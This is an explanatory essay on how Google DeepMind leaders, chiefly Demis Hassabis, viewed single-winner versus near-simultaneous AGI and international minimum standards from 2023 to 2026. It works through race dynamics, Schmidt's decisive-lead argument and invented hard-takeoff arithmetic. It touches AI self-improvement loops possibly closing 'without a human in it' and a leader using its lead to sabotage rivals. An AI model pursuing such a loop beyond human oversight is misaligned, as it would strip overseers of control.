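# Google DeepMind leaders on one or many AGIs and on international minimum standards, 2023–2026

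## The people, the terms and the question

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wants to build one. Between 2023 and 2026 its leaders spoke often about whether one developer will build AGI first and stay ahead for good, or several will build it within months of one another. Safety depends on who the developer is if there is only one, but on rules they all share if there are several, because one careful developer cannot make the world safe when another may be careless.

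The single-winner view is the belief that whoever builds AGI first gains a lead nobody else can close. People who hold it have a reason to want the most careful lab to get there first. Near-simultaneous arrival means that several labs or countries reach AGI within months of one another, and people who expect this have more reason to work on treaties, regulators and common tests. A company can hedge by doing both. Google DeepMind competes hard to build the best models while its leaders ask for common standards.

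Those leaders mix forecasts with hopes, so their statements need careful reading. McDowell (2026) published the transcript of a conversation that Demis Hassabis, then the lab's chief executive, held at Stanford in May 2026. Hassabis forecast AGI for about 2030. He also said he still had hope that the competing labs could coordinate on safety, meaning he thought it was possible. He said that, given a magic wand, he would have had scientists build AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but he knew this wish had not come true. Press summaries often fail to separate these kinds of statement, and can easily present a hope for cooperation as a prediction of it.

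### The speakers

Hassabis was a chess prodigy who designed video games in the 1990s and then trained as a neuroscientist. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, and Google bought the company in 2014, as Gizmodo recounts. The founders' mission was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Pichai and Hassabis told employees about the merger in *Google DeepMind*, and Google presented it as a way to make progress faster and safer. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

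He was Google DeepMind's chief executive until 5 August 2026. Since then he has been its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, now runs the lab as a senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet.

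Legg is Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Scientist. James Manyika is Google's president of research, labs, technology and society. He is also a former co-chair of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, according to *Commissioner — James Manyika*, a profile from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. In September 2026 Legg, Hassabis and Manyika became the directors of the DeepMind Institute, a new platform for essays on AGI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the institute tells readers not to take its essays as Google's official view.

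### The reorganisation of August 2026

In two messages to staff on 5 August, which Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis described a division of labour. Pichai wrote that Hassabis had been spending much of his time on outside engagement, and that the two had long discussed a role in which he could focus fully on shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time and space for the big picture. Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, along with frontier research and the teams for the Gemini app and for developers. In his own memo, which was about delivery, he wrote that the lab must work with "absolute intention and velocity", a passage Axios quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

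Alphabet's shares fell by around 5% on the news, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, who had worked at Google for 27 years, announced on the same day that he was leaving to start a company. A Google spokesperson said the two moves were unrelated, but Axios reported in *Google's AI leadership shuffle* that people outside the company saw them as an indictment of Google's position. The flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late. In one week in June, the lab had lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, to Anthropic. Employees were also protesting against an April contract that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks.

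*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports a different worry among three of the lab's engineers, who said that power was moving from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and that the lab was losing some of its independence. Google denied this, and its spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the lab would keep its research autonomy.

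The Information thought the change meant little, since Kavukcuoglu already ran the lab from day to day and Hassabis would remain its public face. An earlier appointment lends this some support. Reuters, in *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025), reported that Pichai had made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect in June 2025, reporting directly to Pichai, while he still answered to Hassabis as technology chief. But that appointment fits the engineers' account just as well, because they describe a slow transfer. The best evidence for their account is that nobody inherited the post of chief executive when Hassabis gave it up.

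Google's motives are still disputed, but the formal change in Hassabis's role is clear, and it affects how much weight his words carry. When he talked about slowing down or sharing rules with rivals before August 2026, he had daily charge of a lab that would have to slow down. Since then he has advised the people who run it.

### What the words mean

Hassabis sets a high bar for AGI, which he defines as AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The DeepMind Institute's launch essay uses the same definition. He has proposed an "Einstein test" as an example of what would satisfy him. A system would be trained only on what people knew by 1911, then tested on whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*).

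Legg places AGI on a scale. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI" can do everything human minds have managed, including devising new scientific theories and composing symphonies. He put the odds of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. So an AI agent that could do an ordinary office job but could never come up with a new theory in physics would count as minimal AGI for Legg but not as AGI for Hassabis.

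Journalists use the term even more loosely. A World Economic Forum podcast about a debate between Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described AGI as AI that is smarter than humans at just about everything, which is a higher standard than matching them. Two speakers can therefore predict the same date for AGI but expect quite different things to happen then. In September 2026, Legg called it premature to declare that AGI had arrived.

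A frontier lab develops the most capable AI models of the day, which are called frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic were clear examples in 2026. The ranking of labs can change quickly. Google's Gemini 3 outperformed every rival in late 2025, and OpenAI declared an internal emergency in response. By August 2026 Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, was telling Nolan that Google's strongest released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. Google's loss of the lead in under a year is some evidence against the single-winner view, but not much, because people who hold that view are usually thinking of a later period, when AI systems do the research themselves.

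Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that makes their successors better. A hard takeoff is recursive self-improvement so fast that rivals can never close a lead of days or months. In a hypothetical example, a lab's AI takes six months to build its first successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The generations take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and the total never passes 12 months, however many there are. A rival that starts six months later finishes its first successor at month 12, by which time the leader has been through as many generations as physics and computer chips allow. If every generation instead takes six months, the rival stays one generation behind and reaches every milestone, including AGI, six months late. Much of the disagreement about whether AGI will have one winner is about which of these cases is closer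 to the truth.

A race to the bottom is competition in which each developer cuts safety work because a rival who cuts it would get ahead. If two labs each plan three months of safety tests and one skips them, it reaches customers first, and the other has a reason to skip them next time. At Stanford, Hassabis called this a prisoners' dilemma, a game theory puzzle in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. This can happen even if no lab is reckless and every lab sincerely prefers a world where all of them test.

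Minimum standards are safety requirements that every frontier developer, in every country, would have to meet. For example, a standard might bar developers from releasing a model until outside experts have checked whether it helps people make biological weapons. Developers could still do more than the standards require. The standards are meant to remove the advantage of doing less on safety than competitors, which works only if they cover every serious competitor and someone can tell who is complying. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* that, in July 2026, Hassabis proposed a body to set standards.

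### Many companies, many countries, many systems

Talk of "many AGIs" can mean at least three things, and a person can believe in one of them without believing in the others.

The simplest meaning of "many AGIs" is that many companies each have one. If three American labs all reached AGI in the same spring, no single firm would have won, but one legislature or court could still bind all three.

Labs in different countries are a harder case, even if only two reach AGI together. If one is in the United States and the other in China, no legislature covers both, and any common rule needs an agreement between governments that distrust each other. At Stanford, Hassabis distinguished competition between companies from competition between countries when he described a "double race". Companies are in what he called a life-or-death contest, and the United States and China are also racing as states.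 Reducing the first race can worsen the second. A strict American law might stop American labs from undercutting one another on safety, but also leave them all slower than Chinese labs that the law does not reach.

"Many AGIs" can also mean many systems that interact, almost regardless of the number of developers. A company that won outright could still run millions of copies of its AGI for different customers, and those copies would bargain, compete and hand each other work. The single-winner view, which rules out having many companies or countries at the top, is therefore compatible with many interacting systems. Tests on one model before release might miss problems that arise only when models interact.

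### When Hassabis expects AGI

His forecasts have moved closer. In May 2023 he told a conference that he expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years", as Fortune (2023) reported, but he didn't give a number or use the word AGI. In June 2025 he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. Early in 2026 he still said five to ten years at the earliest, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. By May he was giving his Stanford audience a date of about 2030, plus or minus a year. In October 2026 he said "I'm updating nearer and nearer" and shortened his forecast to two or three years, in a Wall Street Journal profile that Kanchwala summarised.

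The June 2025 forecast came with odds and the later ones did not. Because 2030 was already the earliest year in its range, the Stanford figure could be much the same opinion, held with more confidence. Press reports also disagree about what he said in between, as Kanchwala points out. The October forecast is harder to explain that way. It implies 2028 or 2029, earlier than any year in the range he gave sixteen months before, and he had not loosened his definition of AGI, which still required the full range of human cognitive abilities. If he is right, anyone who wants common standards in place before AGI has two or three years to write them and get rival labs and governments to accept them.

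## The founding plan for a single AGI project

In 2010, Hassabis pitched DeepMind to the few venture capitalists he could find in Britain. His business plan was the company's two-step mission to solve intelligence and then solve everything else. "And people were quite confused," he recalled in the Stanford conversation that McDowell published. For the founders, solving intelligence meant building AGI and ideally learning something about human minds on the way. Hassabis used "everything else" to mean the big questions in science and medicine, which he thought too numerous to tackle in a lifetime without better tools.

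Those two steps leave open who builds AGI. A company that wants to use AGI for science needs access to one, but it doesn't need to have the only one or the first. The plan requires a single winner only if the founders believed something more. They might have expected DeepMind to reach AGI first, thought one project would be safer than several, or thought that whoever got there first would hold lasting power. These beliefs are separate, so a physicist in a government laboratory could think a single project safest but think DeepMind had no chance of running it, and a company could reach AGI first and lose its lead within a year.

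### Expecting to be first

The founders said little on record about beating competitors. Hassabis said at Stanford that they were "planning for success" even though success had seemed very improbable, and that by 2010 they felt ready to make fast progress.

DeepMind's first years fit this description. Its entire funding was a couple of million dollars, and the founders took no salary. In early experiments, they tried to get a program to learn Atari games, starting with Pong, from only the 20,000 or so pixels on the screen. For what felt to Hassabis like six months, the program kept losing 21–0 to the game's built-in opponent. The money was running out, and he wondered whether they had started ten or even twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and before long it was winning whole games.

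He believed he had noticed something others had missed. He told the Stanford audience that 10 or 15 years ago he was already very worried about a race, which he expected to begin as other companies and ambitious tech leaders realised how important AI would be. In 2010 so few people were trying to build AGI that any serious attempt was close to the front. The investor Peter Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind partly because the idea was so contrarian, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of the company. By late 2012 Thiel would put in no more money, because he found the venture too expensive and too mainstream. If the founders were counting on having the field to themselves, one of their backers thought they were losing that advantage after about two years.

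### One careful project

There is much better evidence that Hassabis thought a single project would be safer. Mallaby talked with him for more than thirty hours for the book, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. He writes that Hassabis "shared the assumption" that a "singleton" offered the best shot at safe AI. In an interview that Rosa Del Mar (2026) summarised, Mallaby described the singleton as one lab that develops AGI on humanity's behalf and makes sure it is safe before release. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre, where they would work only on creating a safe superintelligence. Mallaby compares this to the Manhattan Project's camp in New Mexico and to the secret space station in the *Ender* science fiction novels, whose hero Hassabis identifies with.

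The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "singleton" in a stronger sense, for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which implies lasting power. Mallaby's description covers who builds AGI and when they release it, but not who is in charge of the world afterwards.

Hassabis described his own version of the plan at Stanford, when he explained his wish for a CERN-like facility. He said the best minds would have criticised one another's ideas, tested rigorously and understood each step they took. He accepted that AGI would then have arrived "maybe 10 years later". But the public would not have had to wait for the benefits, because researchers could have turned parts of the general work into specialised systems like AlphaFold to help cure diseases. He said this was his vision for AI "because that's what we were doing".

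A single project avoids the race to the bottom because an extra year of testing only delays it by a year. But it has no competitor to expose its mistakes, and Hassabis's answer to this drawback was to bring potential critics into the project.

Both accounts date from 2026, after the hope had failed, and someone stuck in a race he dislikes may remember his old plans as more cooperative than they were. However, his rivals complained about a similar idea in private emails ten years earlier, so he can't have invented it in hindsight.

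It is less clear who would have been in charge. In Mallaby's telling, Hassabis convenes the scientists, but governments jointly own and run CERN. The Wire's *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know*, another review of the book, gives a third version, in which an international body would oversee the final steps to AGI and someone else could presumably build it. These arrangements would have looked very different from one another to a researcher at another lab deciding whether to join or compete.

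### How the hope failed

Hassabis blames chatbots for the failure of the CERN-like plan, in which the public would have received specialised systems while the general one stayed in the lab. He said that perhaps his only scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well transformers, the neural network design behind today's language models, worked on language. A system could learn language from the internet alone, without acting in the world through robots or simulations. This made AI an important commercial technology that companies could scale up with engineering and money, and customers now wanted the general system. Five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Hassabis told Mallaby that this was wartime and that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn.

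Mallaby dates an earlier break to December 2015, when OpenAI launched. He writes that believers in the singleton saw this as the Fall, when "the serpent brought evil into the garden". From then on, at least two serious projects were aiming at AGI. This was years before anyone could make much money from a chatbot, so chatbots can explain why the competition became so fierce and so fast, but not why there was more than one competitor.

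### Who would check the builder

A single project needs someone outside it to check its work, and DeepMind's leaders tried to arrange this. Selling the company to Google in 2014 made this harder and meant that anyone who trusted DeepMind to build AGI alone also had to trust Google. According to the LessWrong review's summary of Mallaby's account, Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google but disliked raising money. Facebook offered more, but he turned it down after talking to Mark Zuckerberg, who did not see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy the company. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power.

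Suleyman was the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google into accepting an ethics and safety board. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, were among the guests at one meeting of a DeepMind safety board, held at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. They listened to DeepMind's plans and then, in Mallaby's words, "used what they had heard to double-cross him" by helping to start OpenAI. DeepMind probably could not have avoided this risk entirely, because the people with the knowledge and standing to supervise an AGI project were often those who could finance another one.

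The Wire's review lists the Independent Review Panel for DeepMind Health, which scrutinised the company's medical work, among the failed governance experiments that Mallaby documents. The LessWrong review also describes significant tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Pichai, who comes across in the book as a bit short-sighted about AI. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, understood AI's potential better but were not active enough in the company to balance him.

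These efforts are some evidence that the founders did not mean to keep the power of AGI for themselves, since people who did would have had little reason to invite outsiders to watch. But DeepMind's leaders also had a selfish reason to want a board, because it could have protected the company from Google.

### What rivals feared

Neither the reviews of Mallaby's book nor the disclosed emails quote a DeepMind founder saying that the first to build AGI would or should hold lasting power. The people on record as worrying about such power are DeepMind's rivals, whose emails became public through Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on LessWrong, presents many of these emails in order.

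On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI and that, if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, a start-up investor, should begin "a Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he proposed that the mission be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals. A board of five, including himself and Musk, would decide unclear cases.

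OpenAI's founders therefore wanted to be first too, and Altman used the same comparison that Mallaby uses for Hassabis's secluded scientists. Their main disagreement with the singleton idea was about what should happen once AGI existed. Altman thought a "distributed" future seemed safest. In March 2016, co-founder Greg Brockman explained in draft answers for a magazine that many AI agents with similar capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check.

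OpenAI's founders did not reject concentration altogether. In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that giving AI research away could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, understood this as a concern about a hard takeoff, in which open research might help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI first. He replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, and Musk agreed. In July 2017, Brockman listed "Government project" as the last stage of OpenAI's path, with two question marks for the date.

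The best-known remark about DeepMind comes from a February 2016 exchange about salaries, in which Brockman asked how much OpenAI should offer new researchers and Musk told him to go higher. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," Musk wrote, adding that a win for DeepMind would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He gave no source for the philosophy. It sounds like a hostile description of the singleton, which he may have heard about from DeepMind itself, but he was also explaining why he would spend whatever it took to hire people.

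In September 2017, while Musk was negotiating for control of a planned for-profit OpenAI, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him: "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." The email's next sentence says it would therefore be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. The two men may well have shared the fear about Hassabis, but they raised it to argue against giving Musk control. OpenAI (2024) published the email while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit.

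In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, a liaison between Musk and OpenAI, told Musk that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down, and that Musk could influence him. Musk doubted that he could do so meaningfully. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, a survey of the court documents, also quotes undated notes in which Altman wrote "Gotta get there first" and mentioned "race dynamics" against "Demis + brain", where "brain" probably means Google Brain.

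In December 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google unless it changed dramatically, and that humanity's future was in the hands of Hassabis. OpenAI did change, and raised billions of dollars, so his forecast wasn't strictly wrong. But he had thought one lab's lead was close to decisive, and less than eight years later OpenAI's best released model ranked above Google's. That is a reason to be wary of confident claims that a current lead in AI is permanent.

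Nando de Freitas, a former senior DeepMind researcher who reported directly to Hassabis, called most of the claims about the company in these emails "absolute rubbish". "We were simply scientists," he wrote, and he accused Musk in particular of abusing DeepMind's openness. The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024) quotes the reply and notes that de Freitas had by then moved to Microsoft, OpenAI's most important partner, so he had no obvious commercial reason to defend his old employer. His statement is too general to refute Mallaby's claim that Hassabis favoured a single project, but it does count against the idea that the project was a plan to rule.

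DeepMind's handling of AlphaFold points the same way. Hassabis said at Stanford that keeping its predictions proprietary would have been hugely valuable, but the company put 200 million protein structures online for free. He said three million researchers in 190 countries have used them. This is good evidence of how he likes to share scientific results, but weaker evidence about AGI, because a company that gives away a protein database gives up money but very little power.

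The emails are also evidence about whether a single project could ever have succeeded. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, but his LessWrong reviewer is not convinced. The reviewer disputes the claim, in a passage that may be reporting Hassabis's opinion, that competition with China made it almost impossible to stop the race among American companies. The reviewer argues that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have agreed on nuclear non-proliferation, and that Musk and Altman seem to have started racing for other reasons.

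The reviewer has the stronger argument about how the race started. Altman's 2015 proposal named Google and didn't mention China. OpenAI was already a year and a half old in July 2017, when Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's AI ambitions and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Musk has since said that OpenAI exists because he thought Page was not taking AI safety seriously enough. The single project needed other powerful people to trust whoever ran it, and in 2015 some of the richest did not trust Google. A different owner might have delayed the race, but it would still have had to persuade Musk, who had wanted to own DeepMind himself.

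### What survives of the wish to be first

Google has since said openly that it wants to build AGI first. On 20 May 2025, Brin made a surprise appearance at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference, and joined the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's interview with Hassabis (Axios, *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030*, 2025). "We fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI," Brin said, according to VentureBeat's *At Google I/O, Sergey Brin makes surprise appearance*, which called this the first time a Google executive had explicitly stated an intent to win the race.

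Brin stated an intention without giving odds that Google would succeed, and in the quoted sentence he didn't say whether being first would make AGI safer or give Google lasting power. When Kantrowitz asked whether AGI would come before or after 2030, Brin said before and Hassabis said just after. Brin joked that Hassabis was "sandbagging", or deliberately setting a low target.

Kantrowitz also asked whether one company would dominate. VentureBeat reports that Hassabis instead talked about the number of systems that might follow the first AGI systems, which people could use to "shard off many systems that have safe architectures". This keeps part of the founding hope, because a careful first project could pass its safe design on to all later systems. Hassabis said only that "we can imagine" this, presenting it as a possibility, and he didn't say who would own the later systems.

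A year later, at I/O in May 2026, Mike Allen of Axios asked Hassabis what edge put Google in a position to win in AI. PCMag's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) paraphrases Hassabis as questioning the framing of AI as a market with a single winner. It quotes him calling the contest perhaps the most ferocious in corporate history and saying there were "very capable and brilliant people in all organizations". He then claimed that Google had a "broader research bench than the other labs" and was better at putting professional AI into consumer products.

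In this exchange, Hassabis doubted a way of talking about business. He did not forecast that several labs would reach AGI together, and his doubt doesn't imply it, because a market can have several winners even if one company reaches AGI well before the rest. He was also still competing, since he went straight on to explain why Google was strong.

Brin and Hassabis don't contradict each other, because Google can intend to build the first AGI and also expect its rivals to stay in business. The bigger change since the founding years is in how Hassabis hopes to make AGI safe. He once imagined bringing the best scientists into one project. In May 2026 he told Axios, in a separate interview for *DeepMind CEO*, that he was discussing possible safety measures with the leaders of other top labs, though he would not give specifics.

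Hassabis was still uneasy about the speed of the contest. When Allen asked whether he found Silicon Valley's frenetic pace off-putting, he said that people there were a bit obsessed with "just velocity", when direction mattered more.

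## Hassabis on whether being first matters

In June 2025 Steven Levy, a journalist at the technology magazine WIRED, asked Hassabis about an extreme form of the single-winner view, which Levy attributed to Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. As Levy put it, a developer who gets AGI ten minutes before the next one can never be caught, so if China gets it, "we're cooked". Levy added, "You don't buy that, I guess," but Hassabis replied, "I think it's an unknown" (WIRED video, *Demis Hassabis On The Future of Work in the Age of AI*, 2025).

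### Schmidt's argument

The ten minutes may be Levy's exaggeration. When Schmidt made the argument in a TED conversation in spring 2025, he used a lead of six months. He asked his interviewer, Bilawal Sidhu, to imagine that they were racing towards superintelligence (AI well beyond human abilities) and that Sidhu was ahead (Coconote transcript, *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*).

Schmidt thought the rate of improvement mattered more than a six-month gap. He said a developer like OpenAI or Google's Gemini team has 1,000 programmers and is in the process of creating a million AI programmers, which need only electricity and never quit. Because progress then speeds up as superintelligence approaches, he concluded, "I will not be able to catch you."

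Schmidt called AI a network-effect business, which normally means one whose product becomes more useful as more people use it, but his argument depends on AI programmers building better AI programmers. The jump from a thousand programmers to a million doesn't support this argument by itself, because the follower makes the same jump six months later. The argument also requires progress to keep accelerating as the systems improve, which Schmidt asserted without giving a reason.

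Eric Schmidt was more interested in what the loser would do. In his scenario, the trailing side would try to steal the leader's code, then plant spies, then tamper with the leader's model. If those failed, it would consider bombing the data centre. He thought the world had about five years before facing this problem. Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*, reported that he repeated the scenario in Washington that June.

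In March 2025 Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which opposed a US government push for AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project. The paper favored deterrence, transparency and international cooperation, as Fortune (2025) reported. Someone can believe in a decisive lead without wanting to race for it, because if both sides expect the winner to control the world, the side that is visibly about to win is in danger.

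### What Hassabis said in reply

Hassabis recognised Schmidt's claim as the hard takeoff scenario, in which a lead of a few days "could suddenly become a chasm". But he thought events could go many other ways. If self-improvement were more incremental, he said, "being around the same time, would not make much difference".

He gave no odds for either case. Earlier in the video, Levy had asked whether the world would suddenly be different once AGI existed. Hassabis guessed that change would be "more of an incremental shift", because factories and robots still have to obey physical laws, and he thought digital intelligence might need another decade or more to affect much of the real world. He was predicting how fast AGI would change the economy, and an AI lab could still leave all its rivals behind in a few months even if factories took ten years to change.

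WIRED also published a shorter, edited text of the interview, which leaves out the remark about arriving around the same time. Readers of only that text can easily take Hassabis's guess about incremental change as his answer to Schmidt. In the full version, he predicted that AGI would affect the world gradually but said a hard takeoff was possible. He said that a small lead would hardly matter, but only on the condition that there is no hard takeoff.

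### How a small lead could become a chasm

Some invented numbers can illustrate the difference between the two cases. Suppose two developers start with capabilities of 1 and 0.91, in arbitrary units.

If each developer improves at a rate proportional to its current capability, both grow exponentially and the ratio between them never changes. A leader that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead, so when it reaches 100, the follower is at about 91.

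Now suppose better AI is also much better at AI research, so the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of capability. A system twice as capable then improves four times as fast. At time *t* the leader's capability is 1/(1−*t*) and the follower's is 1/(1.1−*t*).

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.1 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 2 times |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.1 | 11 times |

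This is Hassabis's chasm. But the follower reaches 10 at time 1 and 100 at time 1.09, both exactly 0.1 after the leader. If time is in years, the follower stays about five weeks behind, but the leader gets far more done in those five weeks than it used to.

The formula also gives the leader infinite capability at time 1, which is impossible, so chips, energy or physics must eventually slow the growth. If they stop it at 100, the follower reaches that level five weeks after the leader. A hard takeoff therefore makes one developer a permanent winner only if that developer uses its brief lead to stop the others from catching up, for example by sabotaging their computers or getting a government to shut them down. Schmidt's version includes this step, since he imagined the winner having the tools to destroy him.

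The difficulty of research could also grow faster than AI's ability to do it. If the rate of improvement is proportional only to the square root of capability, the follower has reached 99 by the time the leader reaches 100, so being first gives little advantage.

### Whether AI can improve itself

Hassabis has discussed self-improvement several times, usually separating small improvements from big leaps. In April 2025, he told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that an automated researcher able to contribute meaningfully to AI research was a few years away.

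He went into more detail that July, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He was discussing AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve computer programs. It had found faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that neural networks spend most of their time on. Hassabis said it was very good at improving a specific thing people told it to improve, but that an instruction like "make a better version of yourself" was too vague for it.

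Fridman suggested that a long series of small improvements would eventually slow down. Hassabis agreed that it would look that way if small improvements were all there was. He wanted to know whether an AI system could have come up with the transformer in 2017, as Google's researchers did. In July 2025, he didn't think anyone had a system that had clearly made a leap of that size. Small improvements alone would behave more like the square-root case in the example above, while Schmidt's argument depends on something closer to the square.

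Hassabis was also unsure whether AGI would require more breakthroughs, and told Fridman that the odds were about even. In December he leaned towards thinking it would, and guessed that it would take one or two more on the scale of the transformer or AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025).

At Davos in January 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked Hassabis whether AI systems would "close the loop" by improving themselves, so that the winner takes all, or whether AI would be a more normal technology, where followers can catch up. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he said AI "definitely" wouldn't be a normal technology, but that it was unknown whether the loop would fully close. He thought it was possible and might require AGI itself in some fields. He didn't say whether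 followers would catch up. They still could even if AI isn't a normal technology, because a technology can transform the world and still have many suppliers.

His reasons for expecting delays were about science. A computer can quickly check code or a mathematical proof, but somebody has to make a new chemical compound to find out if it works, and robots need hardware. He also thought thinking of a good question or theory was much harder than solving an existing conjecture, so an AI that proved famous conjectures would not have passed his test.

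The problem with the first of these reasons is that AI research is mostly code and mathematics, where Hassabis could "definitely" see self-improvement working. Slow work in chemistry would delay new medicines but do little to delay the next AI model. AI might also become able to improve itself through software alone before anyone has AGI by his definition, which includes working robots. One lab could then pull ahead of the others before any of them reached AGI, in which case AGI would be the wrong milestone for judging whether being first matters.

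Dario Amodei, speaking on the same stage, named obstacles more directly related to AI research. He said AI can't speed up every part of the loop because people still have to manufacture chips and wait for models to train, but he expected the loop to go faster than people imagine.

When Fridman asked whether a later AGI might be a simple self-improving program, Hassabis said this was possible but that he wasn't sure it was "even desirable", because it would be a kind of hard takeoff. Six months later he told the Davos audience that "we're all working on" a self-improvement loop, and he wondered whether it could close without a human in it. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because Google DeepMind can work on such a loop and keep people in charge of it. But the situation looks very much like a race, in which a lab works on something it would rather nobody had because other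 labs are working on it too.

### Evidence from AI research itself

By May 2026 Hassabis was saying that "soft self-improvement" had begun, meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive. AI systems were not yet getting better on their own, but he told Axios that all the leading labs were quite focused on going further. He expected clear gains in the speed of research, along with risks.

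Others in the industry described something similar. Amodei said at Davos that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote code and only edited what the model wrote. He thought models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job. Richard Socher, chief executive of the search company You.com, was starting a company to automate research in this way, and Bloomberg reported that investors might value it at around $4 billion, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). "AI is code, and AI can code," Socher said. Schmidt has discussed this kind of expectation as the "San Francisco consensus", in a conversation that The Singju Post transcribed. As the name suggests, many of the people who share this expectation work in the same place and talk to each other.

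Hassabis's language became more dramatic. In January 2026 he told Bloomberg that Elon Musk's talk of the singularity, the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can understand or control, was "very premature", according to a summary of the interview, Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). Four months later he said that humanity was standing in the "foothills" of the singularity. He then told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms to get governments and economists to hurry up. The phrase is therefore poor evidence that he had come to think a hard takeoff was more likely.

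Research also speeds up less than coding does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab spends half its time writing code and half waiting for training runs. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the same work takes three quarters of the time, so research goes a third faster. If coding took no time, research would only go twice as fast. To speed it up more, AI has to reduce the waiting too, perhaps by choosing experiments better so that the lab needs fewer.

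If better tools double every lab's speed, the order stays the same and a six-month lead shrinks to three. A lab gains on the others only if its tools are better than theirs, which could happen if it kept its best model for its own researchers. So far the leaders have not stayed ahead for long, and Google lost first place while coding agents were spreading through the industry.

On balance, this evidence modestly strengthens the case for a decisive lead. Schmidt's argument assumes that AI can do much of the work of building AI, which looks much more plausible than it did when Levy asked about it. The argument also depends on the advantage compounding. If it did, each generation of models would shorten the work on the next by more than the previous one had, without a matching increase in chips, and the best lab would move further ahead of the second best. Faster coding by engineers is consistent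 with that outcome, but also with all labs speeding up together.

### Why he cares who leads

Levy then asked whether Google felt it had better be first, in case Schmidt was right. Hassabis didn't say yes or no, but said there were commercial and national imperatives, and also a safety reason to worry about "who's in the lead and where those projects are".

Hassabis was concerned that AI systems will carry some imprint of their designers' values, norms and culture. He said the result could be very bad if people build the first systems unsafely or with the wrong values.

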